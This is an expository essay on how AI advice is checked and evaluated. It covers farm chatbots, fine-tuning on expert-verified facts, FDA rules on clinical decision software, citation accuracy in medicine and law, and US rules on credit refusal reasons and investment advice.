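Whether 5 acres is enough for a cow and her calf depends on where the farm is. Extension Foundation, an American organisation that supports public farm advisory ("extension") services, summarises an experiment on this question in *What researchers and scientists say*. Researchers asked three OpenAI models the question 1,000 times each, for a semi-arid county in Texas and a wetter one in Florida. Accuracy ranged from 0.2% to 99.8%, depending on the model. A model that scores 0.2% on a yes-or-no question gives the same wrong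 answer almost every time, so asking again would probably have made a rancher more confident in that answer.

Testing advice in a field is slow, and the results are hard to interpret. Suppose some advice raises yields by 10% on average, and yields on similar plots have a standard deviation of 15%, so about two thirds of plots fall within 15% of the average. If a farmer follows the advice on one plot and not on another, the difference between their yields has a standard deviation of 15 × √2, or about 21 percentage points. The plot with the advice would therefore do worse about 32% of the time, compared with 50% if the advice were useless. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level, the farmer would need about 36 plots with the advice and 36 without.

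Some results are quicker and clearer. In 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025), a phone survey of farmers in Kenya, one woman reports that she put an insecticide dust around her chicken house and the ants disappeared. She can tell without statistics that the dust worked, but she can't tell from the ants' disappearance whether it is safe near hens.

Advice also goes out of date. Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, estimate that pesticide approvals and pests' resistance to products change within one to three years. A dose that an expert verified in 2024 may be illegal or ineffective by 2027, even if the record of it is unchanged.

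Spoken questions add errors before any search begins. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. In its example, a farmer in Embu County phones to ask in Swahili when to plant beans. Software turns her speech into text and translates it into English. The system identifies the crop, fetches a weather forecast and finds planting advice, and a language model writes an answer. Software then translates the answer into Swahili and reads it aloud, 5 to 8 seconds after she asked.

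In Hindi, one such service misheard "mushroom" as a word for mosquitoes and searched for those. Translation programs also read some spellings of the Hindi word for paddy rice as "money". An answer about mosquitoes could be correct and well sourced, and a caller who heard only the answer might not realise that the service had misheard the question. Less widely written languages, such as Gikuyu and Bhojpuri, are even harder. *Generative AI-powered voice technology in agricultural advisory services* (Babu and Ramadugo, 2026) also lists speech recognition and local terms among the keys to developing a voice service in India.

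Farmers who get advice over an ordinary phone call can't open a link to its source. Smartphone users may lack the money for data, as several farmers in the Kenyan survey complained, or may not read the language of the source. Human advisers are scarce too, with fewer than one for every 750 farmers in India and every 1,000 in Kenya, according to Collis and colleagues. The International Food Policy Research Institute's *Two forms of critical AI literacy* argues that farmers who can't see why a system recommends something can only trust it blindly or ignore it. That seems slightly too bleak, since one man in the Kenyan survey described confirming recommendations with an agrovet (a farm supply shop) before applying them. The shop gives him a useful second opinion, though it also earns money from what he buys.

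### Farmer.Chat from document to answer

Farmer.Chat is a chatbot from Digital Green, a non-profit known for its farming videos. The paper *Farmer.Chat* (Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues, 2024) describes the version then running in Kenya, India, Ethiopia and Nigeria. The chatbot's document collection for Kenyan dairy farming included training manuals, posters on cattle housing and a table of banned products. Software summarised and tagged the documents, split them into passages by meaning, and indexed the passages as vectors. It also indexed transcripts of YouTube farming videos.

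When a farmer asks Farmer.Chat a question, a language model identifies what she wants, rewrites the question using the earlier conversation and breaks it into smaller questions. The system retrieves passages for each one, and a model discards the irrelevant passages and ranks the rest. A model then writes the reply. Outside companies supply weather forecasts and diagnose diseases. Farmer.Chat translates questions into English and translates the answers back into the farmer's language, because Digital Green got worse results when the model answered directly in that language.

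Farmer.Chat answered about 75% of questions. Of the rest, 66% failed because the collection lacked the information, 11% concerned crops it didn't cover, and 23% had nothing to do with farming. So about one in six of all questions (0.25 × 0.66 = 16.5%) were unanswered farming questions about covered crops.

To score the answers, Digital Green had a language model break them into statements and compare each statement with the retrieved passages. The paper calls this measure "faithfulness", but it tests whether the passages support the answer. Nearly 80% of answers scored above 0.7 out of 1 on this measure, while 67% scored above 0.7 on relevance, so some answers matched their passages without properly addressing the question.

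These scores compare an answer with the question and with Farmer.Chat's own documents. They don't show whether an agronomist would have given the same advice.

### Teaching a model verified facts

Digital Green's 2026 system makes that comparison. Singh, Ganesh and colleagues started from questions farmers had sent to Farmer.Chat, giving priority to the 20% of question types that make up 70% of the traffic. Four agricultural experts reviewed answers from a language model, marked errors and omissions, and wrote corrected versions. Two reviewers independently scored one answer in five, and a senior agronomist settled serious disagreements. Reviewers agreed over 90% of the time on quantities such as doses, but less often on choices such as organic or chemical treatment, where both options can be sound. The team discarded answers that recommended banned pesticides or omitted required safety instructions.

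A language model then broke 11,966 corrected answers into 110,723 "golden facts", about nine per answer. A golden fact is supposed to be one instruction with the details needed to carry it out, such as applying 60 kg of urea per hectare 21 days after transplanting rice. But in the examples that accompany the paper, the model's prompt splits dose, timing and conditions into separate facts. Splitting them makes scoring easier, but a model could then recall the tomato label's 2 g without its 7 days, or the reverse.

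Digital Green next fine-tuned several models, training them further on a narrower set of examples. It used LoRA, which leaves a model's original numbers unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. Each example paired a farmer's question with the facts that answer it, so the models learned to produce a plain list of facts. A second model, the "stitching layer", turns the list into a friendly reply and adds safety precautions. Digital Green intends this layer to leave the farming content unchanged.

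Operators could run a program between the two models to compare a figure such as "2 g per litre" with the current label. The figure is easier to find there, as a separate item on a list, than in a conversation. The program should also check the finished reply, because the second model may add precautions that weren't on the list.

For scoring, a program breaks the reply into facts again and compares them with the experts' facts:

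recall = (expert facts that the reply covers) / (all expert facts)

precision = (facts in the reply that match an expert fact) / (all facts in the reply)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the experts' answer to the tomato grower contains four facts: use 2 g per litre, wait 7 days, wear gloves, and don't spray before rain. The reply contains three: use 2 g per litre, wear gloves, and remove infected leaves. Two match, so recall is 2/4 (50%), precision is 2/3 (67%), and F1 is 57%. Removing infected leaves may be good advice, but it lowers precision because the experts didn't mention it. As in ALCE, every item has equal weight.

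| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini, unmodified | 26.2% | 64.3% | 37.2% |
| GPT-4o Mini, 12,000 expert-reviewed examples | 50.3% | 53.3% | 51.8% |
| GPT-4o, unmodified | 28.5% | 64.9% | 39.6% |
| GPT-4o, 130,000 mixed examples | 58.7% | 54.9% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, unmodified | 42.1% | 56.2% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, unmodified | 13.4% | 94.2% | 23.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, 12,000 expert-reviewed examples | 15.1% | 84.3% | 25.6% |

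Fine-tuning nearly doubled recall for GPT-4o Mini, though even the best model in the table left out 41% of the experts' facts. Fine-tuning did little for Llama 3 8B, whose precision was high because its answers contained so few facts. All the unmodified models are now old, so the results don't show that a fine-tuned model would still outperform a current unmodified one.

Precision fell in both GPT models. Singh, Ganesh and colleagues accept this because leaving out a safety instruction is riskier than adding a marginal one. That is reasonable for advice about wearing gloves but not for advice about doses, where a wrong extra fact can ruin a crop. They therefore also checked answers to 200 pesticide questions for contradictions with the experts' facts. The contradiction rate was 1.4% (about three cases) for the fine-tuned system with stitching and 3.2% (about six) for unmodified models, a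 difference that could easily be due to chance.

More training data didn't always help. When Digital Green added machine-generated examples to the expert-reviewed ones, GPT-4o Mini's F1 fell to 45.5% with 42,000 examples and 33.0% with 62,000, which is worse than no fine-tuning. It recovered to 52.7% with 130,000. The researchers suspect that the middle-sized sets contained enough noisy examples to pull the model away from the experts' answers but too few for it to learn reliable patterns.

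The tomato grower would have particular reason for caution, because the fine-tuned GPT-4o Mini averaged only 22.7% on when to harvest vegetables, compared with 56.2% on pest management. These figures are rough because the test had only 211 questions spread across 19 combinations of crop and topic.

In a blind comparison, agronomists preferred the fine-tuned GPT-4o Mini to the original in 203 of 308 cases (66%), though they had to pick one even if they saw no difference. But the fine-tuned model scored slightly lower than the original on two general methods that check claims against Wikipedia or retrieved passages. The lower Wikipedia-based score may be due to how little Wikipedia contains about farming in Bihar, but the model may also have made more claims that nobody could verify in Wikipedia.

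The system's main weakness is traceability. Digital Green records the sources of its machine-generated facts and keeps an audit trail of the experts' decisions. But the fine-tuned model answers from its learned parameters without looking anything up, so these records can't show which fact produced a particular dose. When a pesticide label changes, the model may keep giving the old figure until the operators retrain it, even if they correct the fact in their database. Singh, Ganesh and colleagues recommend retrieval where information changes often or users need to know its origin, but they did not compare their system with one that uses it. Both conditions apply to pesticide doses.

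### ExtensionBot and its sources

ExtensionBot draws its answers from more than 360,000 documents from American extension services and links them to sources. Extension Foundation describes three evaluations of it under the heading "Independent evaluation". The page is the developer's own and advertises a product built on the same technology, so the choice of results deserves some caution.

AgriBench, a benchmark run by a consortium at the University of Illinois, compared answers from 27 chatbots without telling the judges which chatbot wrote each one. According to Extension Foundation, ExtensionBot came sixth overall and second among the six agricultural chatbots. Extension Foundation is a founding member of the consortium, but the blind scoring reduces the risk of bias. This round did not score citations or hallucinations, so it offers no evidence about the feature that sets ExtensionBot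 apart.

The second evaluation did look at sources. Four extension weed scientists put 24 questions, some with misspellings a farmer might type, to ExtensionBot, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini. Only ExtensionBot consistently linked to its sources, and it scored highest on herbicide resistance, at 80%. If the questions were evenly divided among the four topics, that score is based on about six questions. The reviewers checked an uncited claim by DeepSeek about resistance and found it was wrong.

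In the remaining evaluation, the stocking-rate experiment, ExtensionBot answered correctly for the county it had information about and said it lacked information about the other. A rancher in the second county got no answer, but he knew he needed to ask someone else.

SCEPTER cites a source for every claim, which is a stricter standard than consistently linking to sources. Extension Foundation also reports no score like ALCE's for how often ExtensionBot's sources support its claims. A weed scientist could produce one in only eight hours if each of the 24 answers contained ten claims and each claim took two minutes to compare with its source.

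### Testing more than the model

A correct and well-sourced answer can still be of little use to a farmer. *Can we trust AI to generate agricultural extension advisories?*, by Koo, Devare and King, describes an early test of ChatGPT on weed control for cassava growers in Nigeria. ChatGPT's answers weren't technically wrong, but some were too general to use and others recommended materials that the growers might not be able to afford. More recently, Nganga, Grossi and colleagues found that AI-generated advice in Kenya did not fully meet the needs of smallholders.

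*Beyond the model*, a May 2026 article for IFPRI by R. Kpodo and colleagues, proposes three levels of evaluation. The idea came from a webinar held by IFPRI, which belongs to the CGIAR network of agricultural research centres. Nobody has yet shown that services evaluated this way give better advice.

| Level | What evaluators examine | In the tomato system |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Factual accuracy, reasoning, handling of unclear questions | Does it answer 2 g per litre and 7 days? |
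| System | Usefulness, ease of use and trust in the field | Does the grower hear and understand "7 days"? |
| Process | Governance, handling of risks, role of human experts | Who replaces an expired label, and how soon? |

Kpodo and colleagues take their main example from Precision Development (PxD), a non-profit that advises farmers by phone. PxD found that people using one of its apps tapped the text labels beside the buttons for temperature, price and language, but only the buttons worked. No accuracy test would have revealed this, yet a farmer who can't find the language button may never understand the advice. Kpodo and colleagues also want results broken down by sex and social group, since a good average can hide poor results for one group.

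Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* describes system-level tests of Farmer.Chat that IFPRI and Digital Green are running in India and Kenya between 2025 and 2027. Researchers watch farmers and extension agents use the app in the field, hold group discussions, survey users about trust and usefulness, and study which questions people ask. They also check whether the answers are accurate and whether farmers could afford to follow the advice and find the products.

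Rural 21 reports only preliminary observations. Farmers engaged most with specific, local advice, and voice mattered most to those with less education. Trust rose when advice matched farmers' own experience and what other advisers had told them. Agreement with other advisers is some evidence that advice is right, but this kind of trust could mislead farmers when common practice is wrong, which is when good advice matters most. If everyone in a district picks tomatoes three days after spraying, a system that repeats the custom will seem more reliable than one that correctly tells them to wait seven days.

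### What farmers trust and what they do

In the 2024 study of Farmer.Chat, some users doubted advice that differed from what they already knew. Their trust grew when they learned that the information came from a verified source, such as the Ministry of Agriculture, and when they had tried the advice on a small part of their own land. "Lead farmers", who pass advice on to 15 to 30 others, often ran such a trial before sharing anything. A small trial is a sensible way to check advice on pests that die within days, but it is much less reliable for yields, where a lead farmer could get a lucky result on one plot and pass bad advice on to up to 30 others.

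These studies didn't compare farmers who saw a source or an explanation with similar farmers who saw only the recommendation. They show that people value a trusted source, but not that it helps them reject bad advice.

The 60 Decibels survey offers the best evidence on what farmers do after receiving advice. Conducted with Digital Green in July and August 2025, it covered 450 Farmer.Chat users in Kenya, 82% of whom called the recommendations very trustworthy. Women trusted the app more than men did, although a smaller share of women found all the information easy to understand (58%, against 66% of men), so understanding alone does not explain the difference in trust.

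Interviewers reminded each farmer of a question they had recently asked Farmer.Chat and asked what they had done about it. The interviewers didn't know what Farmer.Chat had answered, so they couldn't steer the replies. Analysts later compared the reported actions with the advice. Two thirds of the farmers had acted. Of the 282 actions compared, 39% fully matched the advice, 41% partly matched and 20% did not match. In one mismatch, Farmer.Chat had recommended a unit for rearing black soldier flies, but the farmer reported buying pesticides.

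About 110 of the 450 farmers, or 24%, therefore took actions that fully matched the advice, far fewer than the 70% who said they had applied some advice in the past 30 days. The questions differ, since the 70% covers any advice in that time, but the gap suggests that many farmers who say they applied advice interpret it loosely. A partial match could be harmless for chicken feed, but dangerous if a farmer remembers the dose and forgets the waiting period.

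Confidence was an even poorer guide, since 85% of farmers who had applied all of the advice felt much more confident in their decisions, as did 79% of those who had applied none.

| Outcome | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Kenyan phone survey | 67% gave 9 or 10 out of 10 for recommending Farmer.Chat to others |
| Correct advice | Digital Green's 2026 test on questions from Bihar | Best model covered 58.7% of the experts' facts |
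| Adoption | Farmers' reports compared with Farmer.Chat's answers | About half acted at least partly in line with the advice |
| Yield | No measured harvests in these studies | 78% of farmers reported a much better season |

The rows describe different versions of the technology in different countries, so combining them wouldn't give a meaningful overall success rate, and one row can't substitute for another. Farmers can be delighted with advice that is polite and prompt but wrong, and can fail to follow advice that is good. In a survey of over 800 users of the services that Collis and colleagues describe, half of those who hadn't applied the advice blamed a lack of money or supplies.

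The 78% figure is weak evidence about yields because the survey had no comparison group, and a wet spring or a good market price could also improve a season. Over half of the farmers surveyed had been to university or a similar institution, so they don't represent Kenyan smallholders in general. Agri-SAGE measured only simulated harvests, and the Japanese rice study measured scientists' opinions of the advice.

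Measuring real yields is feasible. Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues cite earlier work in Kenya in which text-message reminders raised sugarcane yields by 8%. A similar trial of an AI adviser could give some villages access a season before others and weigh the harvest in both groups. Several partners in the project that Collis and colleagues describe were preparing such evaluations in January 2026. IFPRI's *From Pilots to Proof* (2026) reports one expert's view that many digital farming projects struggle to get past the pilot stage because their backers expand them before evaluating them rigorously.

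### A complete answer for the tomato grower

Until such trials exist, an operator can at least make each answer easy to check. For example, the grower could receive the message below on her phone on the morning of Tuesday 14 July. The product, prices and forecast are invented.

> Your tomatoes may have late blight. Before you spray, look under several of the marked leaves. White fuzz around a brown patch points to late blight, as do dark brown patches on the stems. Rings inside a patch, like a target, point to a different disease. If it looks like late blight, spray today while it is dry. Mix 2 g of the fungicide per litre of water, which is 30 g for your 15-litre sprayer. Do not pick any tomatoes before Tuesday 21 July, 7 days after spraying. Your planned date of 24 July is fine. The dose and the 7 days come from the tomato row of the 2026 label, the current edition. If your packet shows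 other figures, call us before you spray. We assume that your tomatoes grow outdoors, that you have not used this product yet this season, and that it stays dry until evening. From the weather and your description, we put the chance of late blight at 20%. Spraying costs about €60 per hectare and pays on average if the chance is above 7.5%, but you may prefer to take more or less risk than that. Send a photo to our agronomist this morning if you can't tell which disease it is, many plants already have brown stems, you need to pick before 21 July, or any of our assumptions is wrong.

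The inspection comes first because the rest of the advice depends on the diagnosis. Because the forecast is dry, she can wait for the agronomist's reply and still spray the same day.

The answer should include a separate instruction about the packet because an old one may carry the superseded label, which says 3 g and 3 days. Just telling her to follow the packet could lead her back to the mistake that the current label corrects.

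Few people could remember all of this message if it were read aloud over the phone. A voice service should first repeat the crop and the product and ask her to confirm them, which would catch a mix-up like the one between mushrooms and mosquitoes. It should then describe the signs of late blight and let her call back after she has looked at the leaves.

When she does, it should tell her only to put 30 g in the 15-litre sprayer and not to pick before Tuesday 21 July, because that is all she needs to act. She has no sums to do, since the amount is for her own sprayer and the wait is given as a date. A lead farmer in the 2024 study asked Farmer.Chat to avoid mathematics. An ordinary program should insert both figures from the label record into sentences that a native speaker has checked, so that no translation model can change them.

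The service should then ask her when she can start picking. If she answers "Friday", her answer reveals a misunderstanding that a written message would not have revealed. Each exchange takes 5 to 8 seconds, so two such questions add 10 to 16 seconds to the call. The service should also offer her a key to press for the agronomist and mention that the figures come from this year's label.

After advising a farmer on spraying a crop, an AI system can text her the dose, the first picking date and the label's registration number. Even if she can't read the message, a relative or the farm shop can compare it with the packet. She can also show it to the wholesaler when he asks when she sprayed.

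## Medical, legal and financial advice

A doctor who prescribes a drug, a lawyer who files a brief and a bank that refuses a loan usually have to give someone their reasons, whereas a tomato grower can decide whether to spray on any grounds she likes. Law or professional practice partly determines what counts as an adequate reason. Medicine, law and finance differ in how much of the reason anyone can check and how soon a mistake becomes apparent.

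### A basis that a doctor can review

An adequate reason for a treatment links evidence about patients in general to facts about one patient. If a system recommends a lower dose because of weak kidneys, the doctor can confirm the kidney result in the patient's record in a minute. Reading the trial behind the dose could take her an hour, so she will usually just check the dose against a guideline she knows. If both checks miss an error, the patient bears the harm. The harm may appear within hours after an overdose or years after a missed tumour, and in either case doctors may attribute it to the disease instead of the advice.

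US law contains a legal test of whether a doctor can check advice. Software that helps to diagnose or treat disease can count as a medical device, which brings it under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and may oblige its maker to get clearance before selling it. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted advisory software that meets four conditions:

- it doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace
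- it works from medical information, such as test results and clinical guidelines
- it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient
- its purpose includes enabling the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them

Software that fails any condition remains a device. Its maker may still sell it, subject to the FDA's rules for devices.

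FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 6 January and reissued on 29 January, gives the agency's current interpretation of these conditions. The guidance is not binding, and makers may satisfy the review condition in other ways. The FDA recommends that they state in plain language which professionals and patients the software is for, what information it needs, and how they developed and validated it. The description should let a doctor judge whether the data came from patients like hers and which groups the software hasn't been tested on. For each patient, the software should also point out missing or unexpected data. The most relevant information should come first, since doctors have little time to review it between appointments.

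The FDA doesn't accept that a doctor can independently review software's advice on an urgent decision, because she is unlikely to have time. It also expects urgency to increase overreliance, which it calls automation bias. Software that predicts heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can escape enforcement, but it is regulated as a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. At the FDA's public briefing in March, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that some predictions within 24 hours may still pass. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA hasn't specified when a decision becomes "time critical".

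Two of the FDA's examples concern digoxin, a form of the heart drug that Swartout's program advised on. Software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin can stay outside the device rules. The rules do cover software that estimates the likelihood of digoxin poisoning and indicates an antidote, because it directs a specific treatment in an emergency. The doctor would have time to read the sources behind the potassium warning but not those behind the antidote, even if both sets were equally good.

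The FDA also distinguishes a single specific instruction from a recommendation, and normally expects software to offer a list of options. But it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Someone still has to decide that no other option is reasonable, which may be the question the doctor wanted help with.

The review condition concerns whether the software is meant to let doctors review the basis for its advice. Doctors might still never open the page of evidence, even if it is excellent. The FDA may ask a maker for usability tests showing that doctors can review the basis, but at the briefing it had no specific recommendation on what testing would show this.

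The condition also doesn't clearly require a faithful explanation. The FDA wants doctors to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient, but at the briefing it said only that language models may qualify if they sufficiently enable independent review. A citation to the right guideline might therefore meet the condition even if the model added it afterwards to justify its answer, since the doctor could review the guideline either way.

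Software that advises patients directly never qualifies for the exemption, however good its sources. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency is considering whether patients are less able to judge an output's reliability. It asks a similar question about generalists who use a tool outside their specialty, and also asks about chatbots that become more directive during a conversation. A system could begin by listing possible causes of chest pain and end by telling the patient to stay at home. The paper sets no new requirements, and Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that formal guidance is still to come.

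### Medical citations

*When fluency outpaces provenance* points out that a medical source can support a claim and still be inadequate for the user's situation. For example, a trial in young men may be a poor basis for treating an 80-year-old woman.

SourceCheckup, an automated audit that Kevin Wu, James Zou and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, tests whether the sources a language model cites support its statements. The researchers put 800 medical questions to seven models. A language model then judged about 58,000 pairs of statements and cited sources, and doctors checked a sample of the judgements. Depending on the model, the cited sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of answers. GPT-4o with web search did best, but about 30% of its statements were unsupported, and nearly half its answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

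Those last two figures show that the unsupported statements cluster in some of the answers. If each statement independently had a 30% chance of lacking support, only 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported (0.7⁵ = 0.17), but about half of the answers were. A doctor who finds one bad citation therefore has good reason to distrust the rest of that answer. The models are old, and newer ones may do better, but this reason for distrust doesn't depend on the exact rate.

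Doctors don't always check AI answers closely. In interviews for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, American and Dutch family doctors said they compared answers with their own knowledge and gut feeling, reread them, or asked the model further questions. Some also looked at the sources and felt more secure when they saw reliable ones. Gut feeling built on years of practice is useful and takes only a few seconds, but it is probably better for spotting badly wrong answers than a plausible but wrong dose of a drug the doctor rarely prescribes.

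### Doctors who see an explanation

The best recent experiment on explanations for doctors is a randomised one by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. In it, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases in their own words, using a short description and at least one scan per case. One group worked without AI, and the others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats, with its mistakes left in.

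| What GPT-4 supplied | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Radiologists who followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked | 65% for the top one | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

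Reasoning also beat the plain diagnosis by 7.2 points, though the plausible range is 0.3 to 14.2. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the steps help doctors spot errors and override them. The last column supports this only when reasoning is compared with the ranked list, because radiologists who saw reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation.

Another result makes the conclusion more doubtful. When GPT-4 had the right diagnosis but gave faulty reasoning for it, 94% of radiologists accepted the diagnosis, compared with 91% when the reasoning was sound. If they had been checking the steps, faulty reasoning should have made them less likely to accept the diagnosis. Perhaps they recognised the right diagnosis from the scan and paid little attention to the text, or perhaps seeing an argument persuaded them, whatever it contained.

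Part of the gain may also come from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason raised its own accuracy by 5 points. The advantage of reasoning remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference in accuracy. It disappeared when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases on which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, but that removed many of the cases where advice could make a difference. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so the experiment doesn't show complementary performance. Practising doctors have the patient's history and can order another test, which might change the result in either direction.

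Designers have reason to be careful with ranked lists of diagnoses, which they might otherwise choose because doctors are trained to consider several diagnoses and the FDA prefers software that offers options. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diseases looks complete, so a doctor stops trying to think of a sixth. The FDA's preference may still be right for treatments, where the reasonable options are often few and known.

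Explanations of image-reading models have had smaller effects. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans alone, then with an AI prediction, then with a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the map, and the last increase could easily be due to chance. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with plain AI advice and 82.7% when it came with explanations. With the explanations, 34 of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same, so a clinic would have to measure its own doctors to know whether the explanations helped them.

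### Legal citations

A legal argument needs authority, usually a statute or an earlier decision, and an explanation of why that authority applies to the client's facts. Lawyers can dispute how well a case fits, and a judge decides, but the citation itself is a matter of fact. Any lawyer can check in seconds whether the case exists by searching a legal database. Confirming that it contains the stated rule means reading the relevant pages, which might take ten minutes. To see whether the case is still good law, the lawyer can use a citator, which lists later decisions that followed, criticised or overruled it.

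Companies that sell legal research tools have claimed to solve the problem of hallucination. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and Surani (2024) quote LexisNexis's promise of "hallucination-free" legal citations and test three products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that answer from legal documents. Each product hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4 without a legal database.

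The test counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or if it cited a source that didn't support it, so the figures don't mean a third of the cited cases were invented. In one example, a Thomson Reuters product described a provision that the federal bankruptcy rules don't contain. In another, the LexisNexis product relied on a test for abortion restrictions that the Supreme Court overruled in 2022.

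These results describe products from the spring of 2024 and shouldn't be taken as current error rates. In October 2025, Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models, tested ChatGPT and three newer legal research products, and all four scored higher overall than lawyers who answered the same questions without AI. The test didn't include LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters, so it doesn't show how much their tools have improved.

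Invented cases still reach court despite better tools. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found that a party had relied on hallucinated material, and it held more than 500 by late 2025. Many involve people who represented themselves. Nobody knows how many filings used AI, so the total does not show how often the problem occurs, and courts now look for such errors more actively than they did in 2023.

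In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, a lawyer for a passenger suing an airline cited decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers couldn't find them. The passenger's lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it had answered yes. The judge fined him, a colleague and their firm a total of $5,000, partly because they kept defending the decisions after the court had questioned them.

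People who use professional research tools still need to check the sources. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 case in California, lawyers used Westlaw, Google Gemini and a legal AI assistant to prepare an outline, which went into a brief without anyone checking the citations. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two referred to cases that didn't exist. The retired judge handling the dispute found the argument persuasive enough to look up the cases. He rejected the lawyers' request and ordered the two law firms to pay $31,100 towards the other side's costs.

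Experts may skip a ten-minute check because errors seem rare and the checks add up. If a tool gets one citation in 50 wrong, a lawyer who has confirmed 30 good ones may well conclude that the rest are fine. But a brief with 20 citations would have a 33% chance of containing at least one bad one (1 − 0.98²⁰). Checking all 20 would take her more than three hours, which could use up most of the time the tool had saved. If several lawyers work on the brief, each may also assume that another has checked the citations.

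Before a lawyer files a brief, a program can use a database to look up all 20 cases cited, but she still has to read them and remains responsible for the brief. In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a brief certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into its legal claims, and relying on a chatbot is no defence.

In court, an opponent has every reason to look for errors and may find a false citation within weeks. No such opponent is checking a contract while it is being drafted, so if an AI system misstates the law on an early termination clause, the error may go unnoticed for years, until one side tries to end the contract.

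### Reasons for refusing credit

Applicants can't look up the reasons for a loan refusal in a public database, so American law makes the lender responsible for explaining it. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give a consumer the specific reasons for a refusal or tell her that she can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally requires the lender to notify her within 30 days of receiving a completed application. Citing only internal policy or a score below the pass mark isn't specific enough.

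The official commentary on Regulation B also requires the stated reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered. A lender would violate this faithfulness requirement by giving a sensible reason that played no part in the decision, even if that reason could have justified the refusal. The Act has no exception for models that are hard to explain.

Lenders usually choose the reasons from a standard list of short, numbered phrases called reason codes. A hypothetical lender's scoring system might award points for four factors and approve anyone with at least 200 points.

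| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of applicants who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 70 | 72 | 85 |
| Card balances relative to limits | 40 | 50 | 65 |
| Age of oldest account | 20 | 38 | 40 |
| Income relative to debts | 55 | 45 | 60 |
| Total | 185 | 205 | 250 |

The commentary allows the lender to pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below those who just passed. The main reason on her notice would then be the age of her oldest account, where she is 18 points short, followed by her card balances, where she is 10 short. The commentary also allows the lender to compare her with all applicants, which puts card balances first, at 25 points short, and account age second, at 20. Both notices would be accurate. Lenders with more complex models can use Shapley values to measure each factor's share, but they still have to choose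 a comparison group and decide which code fits a group of related inputs.

Suppose the lender compares her with applicants who narrowly passed and sends a notice that reads "length of credit history; proportion of balances to limits". The commentary doesn't require the lender to explain how or why either factor counted against her. She opened her first account 14 months ago, so the main reason is true, but she can only wait for her history to lengthen. She could lower her balances relative to her limits, but the notice doesn't specify how much would be enough.

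If she owes $2,400 on a card with a $3,000 limit, paying off $1,500 would cut her balance from 80% of the limit to 30%. If that earned her 20 more points, her score would be 205 and she would get the loan, even though her short credit history, the lender's main reason for refusing her, would not have changed. The lender could have told her this with a one-sentence counterfactual: "We would have approved this application if your card balance had been $900." Lenders may hesitate to write such sentences, because an applicant could borrow the $1,500 from a relative and raise her score without becoming any safer to lend to.

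An applicant who is refused credit can at least check the facts. If the refusal was based on a credit bureau's report, the lender has to name the bureau, and she can get a free copy and dispute any errors. The bureau usually has 30 days to investigate. If the report lists somebody else's unpaid bill, the reason code "payment history" prompts her to look for it. But she can't check whether 20 points is a fair score for a short credit history. That takes the lender's data, and in practice a regulator or the lender's own reviewers would have to do it.

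When a borrower stops paying, the lender learns that its model misjudged the risk. But if the lender refuses someone who would have repaid, the mistake never appears in the data, because that person never got a loan. The lender could approve a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse and see how many repay, though it would have to accept some losses.

### Investments that suit the customer

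Investment returns arrive too late and depend too much on luck to be a useful check on advice. American rules focus on how well a recommendation fits the customer. Under Regulation Best Interest, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2019, a broker needs a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation is in a retail customer's best interest, given her finances, aims, time horizon and tolerance for risk. The broker must also consider the recommendation's risks, rewards and costs. Registered investment advisers, including automated ones, owe their clients a fiduciary duty, which also requires advice in the client's best interest.

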